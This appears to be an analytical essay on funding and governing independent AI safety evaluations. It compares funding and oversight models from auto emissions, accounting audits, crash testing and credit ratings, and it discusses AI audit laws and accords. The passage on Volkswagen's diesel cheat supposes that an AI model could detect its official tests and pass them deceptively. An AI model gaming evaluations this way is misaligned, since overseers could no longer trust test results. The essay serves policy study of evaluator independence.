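Depending on one source of money is also risky because the money can disappear. FTX had put $500 million into Anthropic, and its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was a prominent backer of work on AI risk. After FTX collapsed in 2022, grantees of its Future Fund faced demands to return money, according to Transformer. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs the charity Wild Animal Initiative, told the Associated Press that effective altruists, who try to give where it does the most good, have learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder.

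The new wealth could recreate this dependence even with more donors, because thousands of Anthropic employees would all have less to give if the company's share price fell. In the first three days of trading, the price dropped from about $95 to $87.64. This cut the estimated value of the Public Benefit Fund, employees' pledges and the match by $12 billion, more than six times the AI safety field's expected funding for 2026.

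### What the remedies cost

Refusing donations from AI companies' employees, as METR does, is easy to explain but means giving up a lot of money. About half of Anthropic's staff take part in its donation programme, and their pledges and the match are worth some $66 billion at the initial share price. A group could instead refuse a donor's money only for work on that donor's company and its competitors. It would give up less money, but a gift for other projects would free funds for that work, so the separation would be mostly nominal.

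Capping any one donor's share of a group's income would reduce concentration but leave some money unspent. If every group caps that share at a fraction *s*, a donor can give at most *s*/(1 − *s*) times what everyone else gives. On the 2026 figures, other donors give about $850 million. With a cap of one-half, Coefficient could give about $850 million of its planned $1 billion, leaving $150 million unspent. With a cap of one-third, it could give only about $425 million, leaving $575 million unspent. The actual unspent amounts would probably be larger, because other donors' money isn't spread evenly across the groups that Coefficient supports.

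Caps also give new donors a reason to join. If a group wants no more than half its income from one source, each dollar from another donor lets it accept roughly one more dollar from Good Ventures.

Disclosing large donors' AI holdings would cost almost nothing, though some donors would object to the loss of privacy and give elsewhere. Publishing only broad ranges would reduce that objection. Readers often have to guess at donors' stakes now. Disclosure wouldn't remove those stakes, but it would let readers be more careful where a donor has the most to gain.

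Donors who make an irrevocable transfer give up the shares and the freedom to change their minds. If the charity keeps the shares, its grantees' future income still depends on the company. Selling them ends that dependence but gives up any later rise in value, which can be enormous. FTX's estate sold its Anthropic stake for $884 million in 2024, and the same shares would now be worth many times as much. A charity that had sold at that price would have been more independent but would have had much less money. Independent trustees with no say over grants could decide when to sell, but grantees could still know about the shares and benefit if the price rose.

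Having many small donors protects a group best against pressure, because it can lose any one of them and keep working. But replacing Coefficient's $36 million grant to Redwood would mean recruiting 36,000 people to give $1,000 each. Small donors also rarely have time to judge technical research, so they may follow the same few advisers as large donors.

Individuals are most useful in politics. American law limits each person's direct gifts to a candidate to about $7,000 per election cycle, so the number of donors matters more than their wealth. Individuals can also fund the lobbying groups that private foundations struggle to support. Some people who work on building the AI safety field want more individuals to give quickly and publicly to projects that large funders consider too risky, before the Anthropic money arrives. Their own organisations could benefit from this haste. Their case is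 strongest for watchdogs and lobbying, where a group's credibility depends largely on its distance from the companies. It is weaker for technical evaluations, because a donor in a hurry may not be able to tell good work from bad.

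## Funding arrangements that separate payment from influence

Since every kind of payer can have an interest in the findings, the alternative to looking for a neutral one is to limit what the payer can do. Five decisions determine how far a payer can steer an evaluation:

- Who chooses the evaluator? A company that chooses can look for a lenient one, or for one that already shares its views.
- Who sets the fee? If it is too low, the evaluator can't afford to do the work properly, as happened with Gujarat's pollution auditors.
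- Who can end the contract? In the rehiring formula, this power is what makes an adverse report costly.
- Who owns the report? The owner can delay it, cut it or leave it unpublished.
- Who checks the checker? Without a check, an evaluator can be careless or corrupt even if the payer has no power over it.

OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over what independent auditors could publish, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026), which relays a Reuters investigation. Anthropic acknowledged approving reports by new evaluators.

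Four American arrangements from other industries put these decisions in different hands.

| Arrangement | Who pays and sets the amount | Who chooses the evaluator | Who can end the payments | Who controls publication | Who checks the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health Effects Institute | The environmental regulator and vehicle makers, about half each, by agreement | The institute's research committee | Either sponsor, by not renewing | The institute | A separate review committee |
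| Company audits since 2002 | The audited company, by negotiation | Independent directors of that company | The same directors | The law makes the auditor's opinion public | A public board with its own compulsory fee |
| Insurance Institute for Highway Safety | Car insurers, voluntarily | Nobody, as the institute runs its own tests | Insurers, but not carmakers | The institute | Carmakers and the government, which can repeat the tests |
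| Credit ratings before the 2008 crisis | The borrower, by negotiation | The borrower | The borrower | The agency, though a borrower could drop it first | The financial regulator, but only from 2007 |

### Two payers with opposing interests

In 1977 Congress made carmakers responsible for showing that their emission controls did not endanger health. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had reason to distrust the carmakers' research, and the carmakers distrusted the EPA's. In 1980 the EPA and the carmakers set up the Health Effects Institute, with Archibald Cox, the former Watergate prosecutor, as its first chair. One committee of scientists picks and oversees the studies. A second committee that plays no part in that work reviews the results and publishes a commentary with them. The sponsors can suggest topics, but the institute publishes its findings whether or not the sponsors like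 them.

The Health Effects Institute's best-known test came after a Harvard study found a death rate 26% higher in the dirtiest of six American cities than in the cleanest. In 1997 the EPA based strict new limits on fine particles partly on that study, and industry groups demanded the data. Harvard had promised the participants confidentiality, so it asked the institute to arrange a reanalysis. A team led by Daniel Krewski at the University of Ottawa got the raw data and in 2000 put the difference at 28%, a result that supported the costly rules even though carmakers had helped to pay for the work.

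The institute has also published corrections in the other direction. In 2002, researchers on one of its largest studies discovered that their statistical software's settings had inflated their estimate of the rise in daily deaths linked to a given increase in particle pollution. The corrected estimate was 0.27% instead of 0.41%, and the institute published the new figures.

These are two well-known successes rather than a systematic comparison with other funders, so they show that joint funding can work but not how often. The design also depends on conflict between the sponsors, which gives each a reason to object if the other interferes. A fund shared by AI companies and a government that wants them to succeed would lack that protection. The reanalysis took about three years, which would be too slow for most AI evaluations.

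### A public board that inspects the auditors

In 2000 Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for providing it with other services. Enron collapsed the next year. Congress responded in 2002 by restricting the other services auditors could sell to their clients, giving independent directors the power to hire and fire auditors, and creating the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect auditors' work.

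Most of the board's money comes from a compulsory fee on listed companies, divided according to their market value. Its budget was about $400 million in 2025. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, appoints the board's members and approves the budget, so a company that dislikes an inspection can't withhold its share. But Congress left the original conflict of interest in place when it created the board to check auditors, because the audited company still chooses and pays its own auditor.

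Some good evidence suggests that having someone check the auditors helps. Phillip Lamoreaux's 2016 study looked at foreign auditors of companies listed in the United States. It compared auditors in countries that let the board inspect them with auditors in countries that did not, such as China at the time. Those the board could inspect were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report serious weaknesses in its financial controls. Countries that admit foreign inspectors may differ in other ways, but this evidence is more convincing than a simple before-and-after comparison.

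However, the board's own inspectors found that the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion in 39% of the audits they examined in 2024, down from 46% the year before. The average audit is probably better, because the board deliberately picks many risky ones to inspect. An opinion without enough evidence may also still be right.

The inspectors were also open to influence. Between 2015 and 2017, the accounting firm KPMG obtained confidential lists of its audits that the board planned to inspect. One source had just left the board for a job at KPMG, and another, still at the board, was hoping for one. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. Tirole's model covers this problem, since the reward for helping the firm was a job rather than a visible payment.

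### Payers who lose money when the product is dangerous

Car insurers fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, so carmakers can't fire it. Insurers pay out when people are hurt, which gives them a financial reason to want accurate crash tests. The institute also generally buys its test cars from dealers, so it doesn't need a carmaker's permission to test them.

In 2012 the institute introduced a test in which only a front corner of the car hits a barrier. Only three of the first 11 cars tested, all luxury or near-luxury models, earned one of the top two ratings. Carmakers strengthened their designs, and good ratings later became common. The institute's research also found that drivers of cars with the top side-impact rating were 70% less likely to die in a driver's-side crash than drivers of cars with the lowest rating. Careful drivers may choose safer cars, which would exaggerate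 the benefit, but the difference is large.

Insurers can raise premiums for drivers who get traffic tickets, and critics cite this financial interest when the institute argues for traffic cameras. The institute is most credible where reducing injuries also reduces insurers' costs.

An AI equivalent could test any model on public sale, but it could not buy an unreleased one. Insurers would also need to face large claims for the harm AI causes. Cars injure people often enough for insurers to estimate their losses, whereas one flaw in a widely used AI model could produce thousands of claims at once. Insurers usually cap what they will pay, so an insurer with a $500 million cap has no financial reason to care whether a disaster costs $1 billion or $1 trillion.

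### Ratings that borrowers paid for

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. Investors used to pay for the ratings, but in the 1970s the main agencies began charging the borrowers. By the early 2000s, banks that packaged mortgages into securities could ask several agencies for a provisional rating and hire the agency that gave the most favourable one. High ratings mattered more to the banks than accurate ones because many investors could buy only highly rated securities.

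The US government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found in 2011 that the rating agency Moody's had given its top rating to about 30 mortgage securities every working day in 2006. Moody's later downgraded 83% of that year's top-rated securities. Payment by borrowers was one cause, but the agencies also relied on poor models and underestimated how far house prices could fall.

Older bond ratings help isolate the effect of payment. Moody's began charging borrowers for ratings in 1970, and Standard & Poor's did the same in 1974. In a 2012 study, John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. While only Moody's charged borrowers, its ratings were higher on average. After Standard & Poor's began charging them too, its ratings rose and the gap disappeared. The timing makes it hard to attribute the gap to differences between the bonds or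 the agencies' methods.

In 2010 the US Senate voted 64 to 35 for a board that would assign credit rating agencies to certain new securities, so that borrowers could no longer choose them. The final law required the SEC to study the idea first. The SEC never adopted it, so even after a financial crisis, borrowers could still choose who rated their securities.

### Pools, levies and insurers for AI

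*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) is the most direct proposal to take that power from AI companies. Leading companies would each pay 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund. Koivula and Tlaie estimate this at about $10–50 million per company. Six companies paying the top figure would provide $300 million a year, around a sixth of what the main safety donors expect to give in 2026.

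An independent nonprofit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. The fund would choose and pay the evaluators and move them between companies after a set period. Evaluators would have a protected way to report interference, and companies that retaliated would face sanctions. Koivula and Tlaie hoped that the Frontier Model Forum would start the scheme by expanding its AI Safety Fund. The AI Safety Fund now seems to be winding down.

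A voluntary pool reduces the pressure on evaluators to please companies, but moves some of it to whoever runs the pool. Suppose six companies each pay in $20 million, and ten evaluators share the total equally. If one company leaves because of a harsh report, each evaluator's income falls from $12 million to $10 million, whereas an evaluator that worked only for that company would lose all its income. But the pool's manager loses $20 million in funding and has a reason to assign a gentler evaluator next time.

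A compulsory levy, like the audit board's fee, would remove that threat. It might also need a basis other than capital spending, because a company that rents its computing power has less capital spending than one that builds data centres, even if their models are equally dangerous. A levy based on total spending on computing power would be harder to avoid.

Neither a pool nor a levy guarantees evaluators access to the models. Thurnherr and colleagues suggest that public bodies could accredit evaluators, act as brokers between them and AI companies, and require companies to give particular evaluators access. Only that requirement would guarantee access.

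AI companies seem to prefer a standards body of their own. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed one that would test advanced models before release, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). The talks followed an essay in which Demis Hassabis proposed a US-led body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which regulates American brokerage firms. Those firms fund the authority and some industry figures sit on its board, but the SEC supervises it. Without a similar supervisor, an AI version would let the companies both pay for the tests and help decide what counts as a pass.

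Koivula and Tlaie also want insurers to offer lower premiums to companies that undergo credible evaluations. They acknowledge that AI risks are harder to insure than car accidents and say strong liability laws would have to come first. Their historical model is TÜV, the German system of safety inspectors, which grew out of an association that businessmen founded after a boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865.

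TÜV's record also includes a serious failure. TÜV Rheinland certified the quality controls of PIP, a French company that secretly filled breast implants with industrial silicone. A French appeal court found TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021. PIP had paid for the inspections and knew when they were coming. A respected inspector is not enough if the company controls the conditions of the inspection.

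### What companies have agreed to and what the law requires

American rules so far leave AI companies in charge of choosing their evaluators.

| Arrangement | Must a company take part? | Who pays for the evaluation | Who chooses the evaluator | Who gets the findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | No, but six have promised to | The company | The company | A committee of the company's board |
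| California's SB 813 | No | The company | The company, which can pick a state-approved verifier | The law doesn't require publication |
| California's AB 1405 | No, but auditors must register from 2029 | The company | The company, from the register | The company |
| Koivula and Tlaie's fund | No, unless a law made it compulsory | Companies, through the fund | The fund | The plan doesn't settle this |

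Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. Companies monitor their own models, an internal team checks the monitoring, an outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work, and an independent committee of the board receives the reports. The accord creates no legal duty, although Trump called it morally binding.

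According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, the companies have until December 31, 2026 to hire the outside auditor, but the auditor has no deadline to finish. The companies' minimum standards for the controls are not due until January 31, 2027, so an auditor could start work before the company has settled what the auditor should check.

The accord resembles company auditing, except that no public board or other outside body inspects the auditors. Independent directors will see the findings, which is some protection. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, makes a similar complaint, asking who audits the AI auditors. The question is fair, though Desai's firm sells accredited AI audits and would probably gain from stricter entry rules.

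California's rules for AI evaluators go further on qualifications than on payment. SB 813, one of two laws on evaluators that Governor Newsom signed on September 9, 2026, requires a state agency to set criteria by January 1, 2028 for designating "independent verification organisations", which assess the risks of AI systems. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), these verifiers may charge the companies they assess a reasonable market rate, provided the payment doesn't depend on the result. The agency must also set procedures for suspending verifiers over conflicts of interest or poor conduct.

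No company has to hire a verifier. The law gives companies a modest incentive to do so, because if somebody sues over harm from an AI system, a court can consider an audit that met the state's standards. But a company that wants an audit for its legal defence has a reason to look for a lenient verifier, much as banks looked for lenient rating agencies. The state's power to suspend verifiers would have to counteract that.

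An earlier version of California's SB 813 would have created a separate AI standards and safety commission, according to an analysis for the State Assembly. The final law gives the job to an existing agency, which must convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Verifiers must report each year on their methods and on funding changes that affect their independence, but they don't have to report what they found.

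AB 1405 requires the same agency to open a public register of AI auditors by January 1, 2029. After that, only registered auditors may sell or carry out audits of the controls that state law requires for an AI system (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). Auditors may not assess their own work, or assign anyone who, in the past 12 months, had a significant role at the company in what is being audited. Their staff may not discuss a job with the company during the audit, a conflict that the voluntary AEF-1 checklist doesn't cover. An earlier version of the bill would also have made staff wait a year after an audit before taking such a job, but the final law doesn't.

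The law states that reasonable pay from the audited company is not, by itself, a conflict of interest. It also lets members of the public report misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor from the register. But the auditor gives its report to the company, so outsiders may have little to base a complaint on.

Auditors will pay fees that help fund the register, and these could become expensive for small organisations. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) gives the agency's cost estimate for an earlier version of the bill as $5–10 million a year. If 50 auditors split the full cost equally, each would pay $100,000–200,000 a year. The state can charge less and make up the difference, and probably should if it wants nonprofits to register.

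Neither law stops a company from dropping an evaluator after bad news, a gap that Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the legislator behind AB 1405, recognises. Lost Coast Outpost's *‘Evaluators’ Are Supposed to Keep AI From Killing Us All. No Pressure* (2026) reports that evaluators have told her they have to be careful because "we want them to let us back in". A group of experts advising Newsom was due to recommend in November whether California should define an adequate audit and require companies to admit embedded evaluators. Such a requirement could guarantee evaluators some work, but they would still depend on the companies unless someone else assigned them to companies.

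### Work that nobody has to buy

Any compulsory scheme has to define what companies must pay for, and some dangers will fall outside the definition. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed the official American emissions tests because their software detected the test and reduced emissions while it ran. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit with mostly foundation money, paid researchers at West Virginia University to measure emissions on ordinary roads. In 2014 they reported that one of the cars emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. No law required anyone to commission that study, which cost less than $100,000. Regulators then used their legal powers to get an explanation from Volkswagen. An AI model that detected its official tests could pass them in the same way.

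Payers also accept a neutral body partly because it stays out of politics. The Health Effects Institute takes no position on what the rules should be, and carmakers would have little reason to keep funding it if it campaigned for tighter limits or sued them. Evaluation schemes for AI don't pay for lawsuits, campaigns or whistleblowers' lawyers either. American legislatures have made utility customers pay for advocates who oppose the utilities, but no state appears to have done this for AI companies.

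The body that runs a scheme also needs scrutiny, and those who pay for it may be content for it to be weak. In 2019 the Project On Government Oversight, a Washington nonprofit that refuses money from companies and governments, examined the audit board's record. Over 16 years the board's inspectors had found 808 seriously deficient audits by the American arms of the four largest accounting firms, but the board had brought only 18 cases against those firms and their staff, with fines totalling $6.5 million. Many of the deficiencies may not have deserved a fine, but the gap was still large. Fines rose sharply after the SEC replaced the board's leadership in 2021, though it is hard to tell how much the nonprofit's work contributed.

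Similar questions could arise over AI. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Trump has considered a 10-person board to police AI safety, and that OpenAI's Greg Brockman and his wife gave $25 million to a Trump-aligned political committee in 2025. Someone would need to ask how such a board chose its members and whether it treated OpenAI leniently. AI companies and the White House could hardly fund that inquiry credibly. In California, evaluators have the technical knowledge to judge how well the state agency oversees their profession, but the agency will decide which of them can call themselves independent verifiers.
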